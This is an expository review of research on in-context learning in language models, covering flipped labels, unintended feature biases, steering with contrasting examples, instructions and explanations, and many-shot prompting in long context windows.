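Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in their prompts with random ones. They used 26 datasets and six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, each in two prompting set-ups. Performance usually dropped by no more than 5 points, averaging 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input.

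These models seem to have used the demonstrations mainly to identify what sort of text to expect and which answers were available. Given film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can do sentiment analysis as it learned it in training, regardless of which label each review has.

Random labels are a mild test, though. With two labels, about half are still right, so the prompt is noisy but doesn't point to any other rule. A stronger test flips every label, so that praised films are labeled "negative" and panned ones "positive". The examples then consistently demonstrate the opposite of the familiar task.

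In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped labels in this way, with 16 demonstrations for each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score well below 50%. Text-davinci-002 mostly followed the examples, falling from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below the level of guessing.

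Researchers also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning related to the task. Accuracy fell only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. With these labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM, which is instruction-tuned, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning had apparently made the models better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels, but also more reliant on a label's ordinary meaning when it had one. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly reversed this reliance by training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels. On some datasets, the resulting models followed flipped labels, although their training had included none.

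So a model can both recognise a familiar task and learn a new pairing, and the balance depends on the model and the labels. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found that recognition and learning rely on different *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Some heads moved the model's internal state towards the set of answers that suit the task, and others turned it towards the right answer within that set. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 recognised tasks or learned them, and this evidence suggests that such models do some of each.

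More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how well small models can follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled 92.5% of short film reviews correctly. With eight flipped ones, it got 47.4% right, so about half its answers followed the examples and half followed the usual meaning of the words.

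Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Accuracy is more informative, and it was still falling as flipped examples were added. On sentiment, one flipped example lowered it by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so further examples might have led the model to adopt the flipped labels. The prompt also opened with an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which the flipped examples contradicted.

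*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for tasks where the answer depends on understanding the text in the prompt rather than on stored facts. All the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, learned the flipped labels, and they improved with more examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), however, prompting alone worked poorly when the model had to say "No" for yes and "Yes" for no, and fine-tuning worked significantly better. A single failed flipping test therefore shows only that a particular model didn't follow those labels when given that many examples.

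### One wrong label, or eight identical ones

Real prompts are more likely to contain one mistake than a complete reversal. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied this case in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, using four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, they had to work out what some made-up words meant. Without examples, the models could only guess. Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58.

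The drop persisted with eight demonstrations, seven correct and one wrong. After those eight, the learner from the odds table, which assumes that one label in ten is wrong, would favour the majority rule by more than 500,000 to 1 if it had started undecided.

Jiao and colleagues also applied the idea behind h-accuracy to errors, checking which rule explained the new mistakes. In the arithmetic task, the operation from the corrupted example was used in 81% of the answers that went from right to wrong in one Qwen model, and 71% in a Llama model. The models were learning the wrong rule from that example, and the damage varied with its position in the prompt. It therefore makes sense to check whether odd answers match individual demonstrations before attributing them to the model's prior.

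Accuracy also falls when every demonstration has the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models eight demonstrations all labelled the same way, for example as "cat", and then a description of a dog to label. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often. In one test, a single correct demonstration of the other label raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first.

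Liu describes this as the label list overriding meaning. Part of the effect is ordinary underspecification, because "always answer cat" fits all eight examples. In another condition the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", and the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu counts this against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but a person continuing the pattern wouldn't write "dog" either. The effect may also be weaker in chat assistants. When Liu gave an instruction-tuned Llama model the prompt in its own chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points, though a Qwen model behaved differently.

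In practice, the risk comes from software that selects demonstrations automatically, because a search for the past cases most similar to a new one can easily return eight with the same label. Mixing the labels and varying which one comes last avoids the problem. In a feature-bias test, it also prevents the tester from mistaking a model's tendency to repeat the last label for a preference for a rule.

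### Features nobody meant to teach

The tests so far start from a list of rules, but a user's examples also have properties nobody thought to list. Length is a common one. If complaints tend to be longer than compliments, labelled customer messages teach the model length along with sentiment.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts from the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other, and sorted the test inputs into six groups by length. Accuracy for each class fell on inputs whose length didn't resemble that of the class's demonstrations. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew with more of them. On one dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to produce it. Among models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently better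 or worse.

Adding examples made the problem worse because every new example had the same defect. This seems to conflict with the result of Si and colleagues, whose models almost never relied on length when they could use sentiment. The results probably differ because the intended tasks differed in difficulty. Schoch and Ji's main results come from two datasets that researchers designed to be hard, and the base GPT-3 model also relied on shallow cues in the harder sentence-pair tasks. If so, users should worry most about accidental features when they are teaching a task that is difficult for the model.

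A model can also copy the quality of its examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code. Its developers gave it prompts containing either good code or code with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one, and always told it to write correct code. Codex produced more bugs after the buggy prompts than after the good ones, so the developers concluded that it could write better code than it was giving the user.

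They considered the objection that the bugs had confused the model, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because the training data from the code-sharing site GitHub contains plenty of bad code and buggy prompts would have been familiar. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains the result as imitation. Buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts text well will continue a buggy prompt with more bugs. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between prompts with and without bugs widened as the models grew. Here the model does learn from the examples how good the code usually is, but the user doesn't want it to match that quality.

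Models can fail after bad code for reasons other than imitating it. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) asked models to finish half-written programs that contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of correct programs fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. The models had to notice the problem and work around it, which they may have been unable to do. They were small by today's standards, so the rates are only of historical interest.

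A model can also pick up a character from the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) compared prompts that demonstrate a persona with prompts that demonstrate flipped sentiment labels. The model needed substantially more examples to start flipping labels than to take on a persona. The tasks differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model can pick up a manner from examples before it picks up a rule. If someone pastes in ten old support replies to teach a format, the model could also copy the curt tone of the employee who wrote them.

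To test for an unlisted property of this kind, the user can write two prompts that demonstrate the same task, as the Codex developers did, one with careful examples and one with the examples already available. If the model's answers to the same new inputs differ in quality or tone, it is picking up more than the task from the examples.

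## Steering a model with contrasting examples, labels and instructions

If a feature-bias test shows that a model labels reviews by sentiment when the user meant topic, the user can change the prompt in four ways: use disambiguating examples, replace the labels 0 and 1 with words that name the feature, add an instruction, or explain the label of each example. All four help with the film and restaurant reviews, but for some other features none of them helps much.

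### Four changes to one prompt

In their second experiment, Si and colleagues made each change separately to a prompt of 16 demonstrations and measured how often the model then followed the intended feature. The table lists the changes for a user who wants reviews labelled by topic, and the share of test reviews that each GPT-3 model labelled that way.

| Change | What the prompt now contains | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
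|---|---|---|---|
| None | Praised films labelled 1, panned restaurants labelled 0 | 43.9% | 7.6% |
| Disambiguating examples | The same, but with half the examples replaced by ones where topic and sentiment disagree | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Label words | "Source?" before each label, with "movie" for 1 and "other" for 0 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Instruction | An opening request to predict which site the review comes from | 22.4% | 98.9% |
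| Explanations | A sentence before each label that names the site and draws the answer from it | 74.2% | 73.6% |

The instruction-tuned model started with a strong bias towards sentiment, and three of the four changes reversed it almost completely. This counts against the fourth step of the 2023 argument, that imposing a bias works poorly when the model already has a strong one.

The instruction had the opposite effect on the base model, which went by topic even less often than before. A base model only continues text, so an opening paragraph about predicting something from a review may have made the prompt look more like a sentiment task, since sentiment is what people usually predict from reviews.

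### Choosing the contrasting examples

The original prompt covers only two of the four possible kinds of review. It doesn't specify what to do with panned films or praised restaurants, and there are four ways to fill that gap.

| Rule | Panned film | Praised restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 if it is about a film | 1 | 0 |
| Label 1 if it is positive | 0 | 1 |
| Label 1 if it is about a film and positive | 0 | 0 |
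| Label 1 if it is about a film or positive | 1 | 1 |

A negative film review labelled 1 rules out the second and third rules but leaves the fourth. A positive restaurant review labelled 0 rules out the fourth. The user therefore needs contrasting examples under both labels. If they add only negative film reviews, the model may still label positive restaurant reviews 1.

One example can also exclude several rival rules at once. Suppose the film reviews labelled 1 are all positive and long, and all end in exclamation marks. A short, negative film review that ends in a full stop and is also labelled 1 then contradicts the rival rules based on sentiment, length and punctuation. A few such examples are safer than one, because a model may treat a single odd example as a mistake.

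Tamkin and colleagues describe a case closer to office work. An employee wants a model to write commands that create storage folders on Amazon's cloud service, and gives it two examples. By chance, both are for people with Japanese names, and both put the folder in a Japanese data centre. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The model might keep the same location, or it might infer that the location should match the person's name.

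Text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, did both. It moved the folder elsewhere far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the test names, but with the Japanese location, made its answers nearly perfect for other names of that origin. In a long command, the employee could easily have missed the location.

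When the number of examples is fixed, it therefore helps to choose ones that distinguish between the rules, as the Qwen3 tests in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* also showed.

### Averages hide successes and failures

Si and colleagues repeated the experiment for all their datasets and rival features. The next table gives the average share of answers that followed the feature they were steering towards, then the percentage-point change from each remedy. The averages for the dataset's own task exclude the sentiment data, where both models already relied on sentiment nearly all the time.

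| Prompt | Own task, base model | Own task, instruction-tuned | Rival feature, base model | Rival feature, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |

The last column matters most to someone with an unusual task. Disambiguating examples brought the instruction-tuned model to about 52%, although eight of the 16 examples contradicted the rule it preferred. An ideal learner choosing between two rules would be near 100%. The learner from the earlier odds table, which expects one label in ten to be wrong, would multiply the odds for the intended rule by about 43 million. Even if it had started at 99 to 1 against that rule, it would end at more than 400,000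 to 1 in favour. (A learner that expected four labels in ten to be wrong would still prefer the other rule by about 4 to 1, so the model could have been distrusting the labels instead of ignoring them.)

The instruction-tuned model followed the intended feature 52% of the time on average, but its results for individual features ranged from almost total success to almost none.

| Feature the user wants | Unchanged | Disambiguating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
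|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: government document or fiction | 28.7% | 66.0% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Question word: "is/was" or "do/does/did" | 20.3% | 31.1% | 99.9% | 16.5% | 60.6% |
| Religion mentioned in a comment | 58.0% | 78.2% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| Length of a review | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation of a review | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 49.5% |
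| Words shared by two sentences | 39.2% | 51.9% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 42.3% |

The strength of the original bias doesn't explain this pattern. The model initially followed genre less than shared words, yet label words raised its use of genre to 95.5%, while nothing raised its use of shared words above 51.9%. Si and colleagues conclude that it is hard to make a model use features unrelated to meaning by any method. They suspect that models have trouble recognising a feature such as word overlap, since it requires checking every word of one sentence against another.

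That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 could almost certainly distinguish an exclamation mark from a full stop. For punctuation, a bias towards sentiment seems the more likely cause.

The wording must have affected the results too. Label words worked best where they resembled something in the text, such as "government" for a government document, or "be" for a question that starts with "is". For punctuation, the labels were "period" and "other", neither of which refers specifically to exclamation marks. The instruction for review length is worded as a question about whether the review is longer than 40 words, but it assigns 1 to the shorter ones, which might confuse a person as well. Si and colleagues used one wording per feature, so a low score could reflect a poor instruction as well as a model that is hard to steer. They also tested the remedies one at a time, whereas a user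 can combine them.

### People, models and an ideal learner

AmbiBench, the test set by Tamkin and colleagues, compares instructions with examples more cleanly because each of its simple sentences has just two features that could determine the label. Its six tasks come in three pairs:

- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors;
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she";
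- whether the subject is a proper noun, and whether the sentence contains a negation.

In the first experiment, a person or model saw two sentences whose labels fitted both features, and then labelled a third. The instruction either named the feature that mattered (informative) or had the category blanked out (uninformative). Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

With the uninformative instruction, no one could do better than guess on most tasks. With the informative one, the human participants scored perfectly on all but one task. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored almost as well. Every other model did fairly poorly, including the base model davinci and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which are just as large, and smaller models trained with human feedback. A model seemed to need both size and training with human feedback to use a plain instruction.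 Only 84 people took part, and each answered a single prompt, so the human score for any one task is based on a handful of answers.

The second experiment left the category blank and gave up to 20 examples instead, showing the participant or model the correct label after each answer. The model text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants. The participants performed about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and Curie, a smaller OpenAI model, and better than the rest of OpenAI's base models. Neither the participants nor the models matched the ideal learner. Training with human feedback improved results for the largest model but worsened them for the Curie-sized one. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model superhuman, since people may tire or lose concentration over 20 dull sentences.

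People made better use of the instruction than the best model did, but the model made better use of the examples. A prompt writer who judges a set of examples by whether a colleague would understand the point may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the examples will work on a model.

Tamkin and colleagues also asked the two best models to name the missing category after showing them all 20 examples. The models could often do this when the category was religious leaders or proper nouns but struggled with the other categories, even though they labelled the sentences well. Current models are probably better at this, but a model's description of the rule is still weaker evidence of the rule it is using than its answers to disambiguating test inputs.

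In a last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The ambiguity of the original prompts evidently helped by giving the model practice in working out which of two features mattered. The data used to train text-davinci-002 may have contained similarly ambiguous prompts, which would help explain its lead over davinci before fine-tuning.

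### Instructions that go against a habit

These results come from models released in 2022 or earlier. No one seems to have repeated the steering experiment on the leading models of 2026, but several recent studies test whether newer models follow an instruction that conflicts with a strong tendency.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked models to classify a text's sentiment and then return the opposite label. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with no examples in the prompt and "thinking" mode switched off. Their main measure is how often a model still gives the ordinary label when asked for the opposite, counting only texts it labels correctly under an ordinary instruction. The figures below are for short extracts from film reviews, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

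| Parameters | Correct under the ordinary instruction | Still the ordinary label when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The smallest model could classify the reviews but almost never followed the instruction, while the largest usually did. For the models in between, the result depended heavily on the wording. The 9-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation across the three wordings of 37 points on film reviews and 47 on financial news, so it is worth rewording a failed instruction before giving up on it.

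Larger models didn't always do better. When told to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer 17.7% of the time on one dataset, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. In the sentiment test, the models had to choose the label immediately. Letting them reason first, by writing down the true sentiment and then reversing it, ought to help.

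Reasoning before answering can also make things worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, on well-known mathematics problems and puzzles altered so that the usual solution no longer applied. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's problem of multiplying rabbits, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile. The model took this to mean temporarily infertile and solved the familiar problem. Another prompt included an explicit statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, which the model dismissed as a typo.

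Jang and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the non-reasoning Qwen model it was built from. Among attempts in which the model had understood the altered conditions, QwQ-32B answered 49% of competition problems correctly and the non-reasoning model 59%. The set had only 34 such problems and the margins of error overlap, but a second set of 50 showed a gap of similar size. These models date from early 2025, and today's are much stronger at mathematics. The failure still matters because the model had read the condition and then reasoned its way to rejecting it.

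A warning in the prompt sometimes prevents this. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) found that adding a caution against over-interpreting the question substantially improved a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on the altered mathematics problems. The benefit varied a lot with model size and the kind of task.

### Examples that contradict the instruction

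Someone who decides that the labels should follow topic after all may rewrite the instruction but forget to update the old examples. If those include panned films labelled 0, they will contradict the new instruction.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested this kind of conflict on 13 models. The user first tells the model how to answer every question, for example always with "USA". The experimenters then insert between 1 and 50 replies they wrote themselves, in which the model appears to have answered "EU". Finally, the user asks a new question.

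When the required answer was a fixed word or phrase, the share of replies that followed the instruction ranged from 1% for a large Qwen3 model to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 followed it 49% of the time. After three contrary replies, seven of the 13 models were already following the instruction half the time or less. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability did not predict which models would keep following it.

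The models were more robust when each reply was longer and more varied, such as a translation into Russian instead of French. To find out why, the researchers had three models classify each question as "science" or "humanities". This requires reading the question, but the answer is a single word, and the models were as fragile as they had been with "USA" and "EU". They held up well when the replies were varied free text about an unrelated topic. One-word labels are a problem for anyone who builds a classifier by prompting, because a column of them is about the easiest pattern for a model to fall into.

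The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fitted its training, such as always answering that the earth is round, 87% of the time, but it followed instructions that went against its training, such as answering that the earth is flat, 6% of the time.

Reasoning helped here, raising GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% on the fixed answers and from 57% to 92% on the longer tasks. But another model, Hermes 4, sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one. The result probably differs from the rabbit puzzle because rereading a simple instruction helps the model notice that the earlier replies were wrong, whereas a long attempt at an altered puzzle gives it many chances to revert to the version it knows.

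Camassa and Shiller used examples that directly contradicted the instruction. Ambiguous examples that fit two rules don't contradict an instruction that names either one, so failure rates are probably lower in that case. The earlier replies also looked like the model's own, which may influence it more than a list of demonstrations would.

A single sentence can sometimes undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat one word as if it meant another. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model typically finished "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". If an ordinary sentence about a mouse came between the instruction and the unfinished sentence, "mouse" became the more likely ending again. Across 870 word pairs, such sentences had little effect without the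 redefinition, but some reversed the redefinition's effect. The test covers one mid-sized model answering without reasoning, so it is a reason to check the examples but doesn't predict how larger models will behave.

Examples that agree with the instruction don't always help much either, because they add less when the instruction already makes the task clear. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on simple, explicit instructions for multiple-choice questions. Adding three examples raised accuracy for 15 of the models, but the gains weren't statistically significant.

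### What explanations add

In the steering experiment, explanations had the largest average effect on the instruction-tuned model when the user wanted the rival feature. Each explanation stated the relevant feature just before the label. A model that continues this pattern has to write "the review ends with a period" before it gives its digit, which makes it harder to label the review by sentiment instead.

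Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tried explanations on newer models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. They gave each model eight demonstrations and tested it on data designed to cause errors in models that rely on superficial patterns. A person wrote one sample explanation for each label, and GPT-4o generated the rest. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the first round of a hard entailment test.

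| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 70.7% |
| Examples, plus a request to think step by step | 74.9% |
| Examples, each with an explanation of its label | 75.6% |
| Examples, each with an argument for every possible label | 77.4% |

Giving one explanation per example did about as well as asking the model to think. Arguing for every label did better, but it didn't help in every case. When GPT-4o had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, arguing for every label lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9% on test questions from the same source as the examples, but raised it from 65.2% to 70.9% on a trickier set from another source.

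Honda and Oka also tried picking eight demonstrations from as many as 44,000 labelled ones. They chose examples that resembled the new input and covered its different aspects, which doesn't guarantee that the examples contrast. On the trickier data, this method generally helped less than explanations did.

These tests don't show that "think step by step" can replace explanations in general, because the intended task was the ordinary one and the model only had to do it more carefully. When a user wants film reviews separated from restaurant reviews, but the examples also fit another reasonable rule, the model can't work out which rule the user has in mind by thinking carefully. It can learn this from an explanation such as "this is about a film, so the answer is 1".

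### An order of work

With an instruction-tuned model, it makes sense to start with instructions. They are easy to add, they worked about as well on average as rewriting half the examples, and the model can't treat them as labelling errors. With a base model, it is better to start with contrasting examples and label words. After each step, the user should rerun the same set of disambiguating test inputs.

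1. State the rule in one sentence, including what to ignore, and replace arbitrary labels with words that name the classes: "Label each review *film* or *restaurant* by its subject, whether or not the reviewer was pleased." This has failed if the wrong answers match a rival rule. Try a second wording before moving on.
2. Check every example against the instruction. Remove any that contradict it, and add a few contrasting examples under each label. This has failed if the answers still follow the same rival. If they follow a new one, the examples probably share another accidental feature.
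3. Make the model state the relevant feature before it gives the label, either by adding explanations to the examples or by turning on reasoning. If it calls a film review a restaurant review, it can't recognise the feature reliably. If it names the feature correctly and then gives the wrong label, it understands the input but isn't applying the rule, and a larger model may do better.
4. If the feature is something like length or final punctuation, stop prompting and write a few lines of ordinary code. If the feature does need a language model and the first three steps have failed, the remaining options are many more examples or training.

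## Giving the model hundreds or thousands of examples

A user who has tried contrasting examples, instructions and explanations may still have hundreds of labelled examples left. In 2023 most of them wouldn't have fitted in a prompt, and Si and colleagues started their argument from that limit. Today's context windows hold thousands of short examples. Adding more examples often raises accuracy a lot, but mainly on tasks where the model can answer by finding a similar example in the prompt.

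### What fits in a window now

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, and some models now take about a million. Much of this growth had happened by 2024, when researchers at Google DeepMind and the South Korean university KAIST tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with a window of 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with two million, for *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024). Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, gives a window of 256,000 tokens for an open model that the Chinese company Tencent released in July. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* lists a million for the model's successor.

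The number of examples that fit in a context window depends on their length. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used short questions and requests, which average 21 to 27 tokens each including the label, and chat conversations with summaries, which average 168 tokens. The table shows roughly how many of each kind would fill a window.

| Model | Year | Window (tokens) | Examples of 25 tokens | Examples of 168 tokens |
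|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 81 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 128,000 | 5,120 | 761 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2 million | 80,000 | 11,904 |
| Hy3 | 2026 | 256,000 | 10,240 | 1,523 |
| Hy4 preview | 2026 | 1 million | 40,000 | 5,952 |

It takes 59 random examples to distinguish, with 95% confidence, between two rules that agree on 95% of inputs. At 25 tokens each, those examples total 1,475 tokens, which would have fitted in GPT-3's context window. So for very short inputs, the 16 demonstrations that Si and colleagues gave as an example were well below what a context window could hold, even in 2023. If the rules agree on 99.9% of inputs, distinguishing between them takes 2,995 examples, or about 75,000 tokens. At 168 tokens each, those examples total about 503,000 tokens, which still fits in a window of a million.

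### Ten examples against a thousand

Bertsch and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification tasks. In one, the models sorted messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as "lost or stolen card", and in another they sorted requests to an assistant into 151. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random and averaged the results over ten draws. With a version of Llama 2 that had an 80,000-token window, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 50.8 on one task. Accuracy was still rising beyond 2,000 demonstrations.

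Part of the gain comes from showing the model more of the categories, not from helping it choose between rules. Ten demonstrations can show at most 10 of the 151 categories, so the model has no example for at least 141 of them. A thousand examples cover most of the categories. If a task has two labels and two plausible rules, a few examples can cover both labels and still leave the rule unclear, so a user shouldn't expect a 37-point gain from adding more.

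Stronger models gained less. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of the 151-category task. Accuracy rose at first but levelled off quite early. Some of the improvement came from the models learning which labels were allowed, since they invented fewer labels as the number of examples grew.

The order of the examples mattered less in long prompts, except when they were sorted by label. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But on the 151-category task, a version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token window lost 25.7 points when 1,169 examples were grouped by label. A user can easily make this mistake by pasting in a spreadsheet sorted by category. With small numbers of examples, sorting had very little effect because each category had so few examples to group.

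Bertsch and colleagues also compared prompting a Llama 2 model with fine-tuning the same model. With few examples, prompting usually beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On most datasets, the best result came from fine-tuning all the weights on far more examples than the context window could hold. On the 151-category task, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

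### Answering by looking up similar cases

A thousand examples could help in two ways. The model might work out a general rule from all of them together, or it might find the few that most resemble the new input and reuse their labels. Bertsch and colleagues argue that the second accounts for most of the gain.

Their main evidence comes from limiting which parts of the prompt the model's attention could connect. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each demonstration draw only on nearby blocks and the first block in the prompt, while the new input could still draw on everything. On the banking task, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. Blocks of fewer than 10 brought performance close to zero, so the model needs some neighbouring examples to make sense of each one. But it doesn't seem to need links between distant examples, as it might if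 it were gradually building up a rule while reading them.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model combines many examples only when it reads the new input, but a second result makes lookup more plausible. On the banking task, a single demonstration chosen for sharing words with the new input beat a single random one by 51.5 points. With 1,500 demonstrations, choosing them this way gave an advantage of only 4.9 points. A large random set probably already contains some close matches, and the model can find them without help.

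Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested for lookup more directly by removing examples. For each new input, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it or the 10% least similar. They then compared the resulting scores:

$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{\text{score}_{\text{least removed}}(l)}{\text{score}_{\text{most removed}}(l)}$$

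The sum runs over seven prompt lengths $l$, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that removing the most similar examples lowers the score more than removing the least similar ones. The ratio was high for all the classification tasks examined this way, except for one where it was only moderately high.

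Zou and colleagues then gave two large models only the most similar 10% of the examples. On the banking task and the 151-category task, both models did almost as well as with the full set, especially in the longer prompts. Removing that 10% from the full set made both models do worse at every prompt length.

### Whether lookup can choose between rules

None of these experiments used demonstrations that fit two rules. But if models do answer mainly by lookup, we can estimate with simple arithmetic what would happen with the film and restaurant reviews.

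Suppose the model gives a past review $a$ points of similarity for having the same sentiment as the new one and $b$ points for having the same topic. The prompt contains $n$ praised films labelled 1 and $n$ panned restaurants labelled 0, and the new input is a praised restaurant. Each praised film matches it in sentiment and each panned restaurant matches it in topic. If the model adds up the points for each label, the result is

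$$\frac{\text{points for label 1}}{\text{points for label 0}} = \frac{na}{nb} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

If the model gives sentiment more weight than topic when comparing reviews, it will answer 1 whether the prompt contains 16 reviews or 16,000, because the number of examples cancels out. The feature bias remains in how the model measures similarity.

Contrasting examples can change the model's answer, but how many the user needs depends on how the lookup works. Suppose each example adds 2 points to its label if it matches the new review in sentiment and 1 point if it matches in topic. With 500 reviews of each original kind in the prompt, label 1 gets 1,000 points and label 0 gets 500. A praised restaurant labelled 0 matches the new review in both sentiment and topic, so it adds 3 points to label 0, and the user would need 167 such examples to change the answer. If the model instead copies the label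 of the single most similar review, the user needs only one.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. A few contrasting examples that might have been enough in a short prompt may have too little effect among a thousand ambiguous ones. Uninformative examples also seemed to hinder the small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 17, so when contrasting examples are scarce, removing ambiguous ones may work better than adding more.

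Lookup is also a poor substitute for a rule when the new input has no close match. A user who wants to separate film reviews from all others might supply many reviews of films and restaurants. A glowing hotel review should get the label 0, but a model that compares reviews mainly by tone may match it to glowing film reviews and mislabel it. Rules about form are harder still. If the task is to label reviews by whether they exceed 40 words, a model that looks up similar content would have trouble learning it, because a 41-word review of a thriller will tend to resemble other thriller reviews of any length.

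The same problem affects rare exceptions. If two rules agree on 99.9% of inputs, only about three of 2,995 random examples will distinguish them. An ideal learner that trusted the labels could reject the wrong rule after seeing one of those three, but a model that relies on lookup would benefit only when the next exception resembled one of them.

### Selecting examples and generating more

If large random sets usually contain close matches, careful selection should matter less. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports this for 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 and two Gemini 1.5 models 64 examples, selected in one of five ways:

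- at random;
- by similarity to the new input;
- for variety, by taking one example from each of 64 clusters;
- in order from easy to hard;
- by difficulty, using only hard examples.

The four deliberate methods beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and chance alone would account for some of those. Choosing examples for variety did best, mostly in classification, where it significantly beat random choice in 6 of 15 comparisons.

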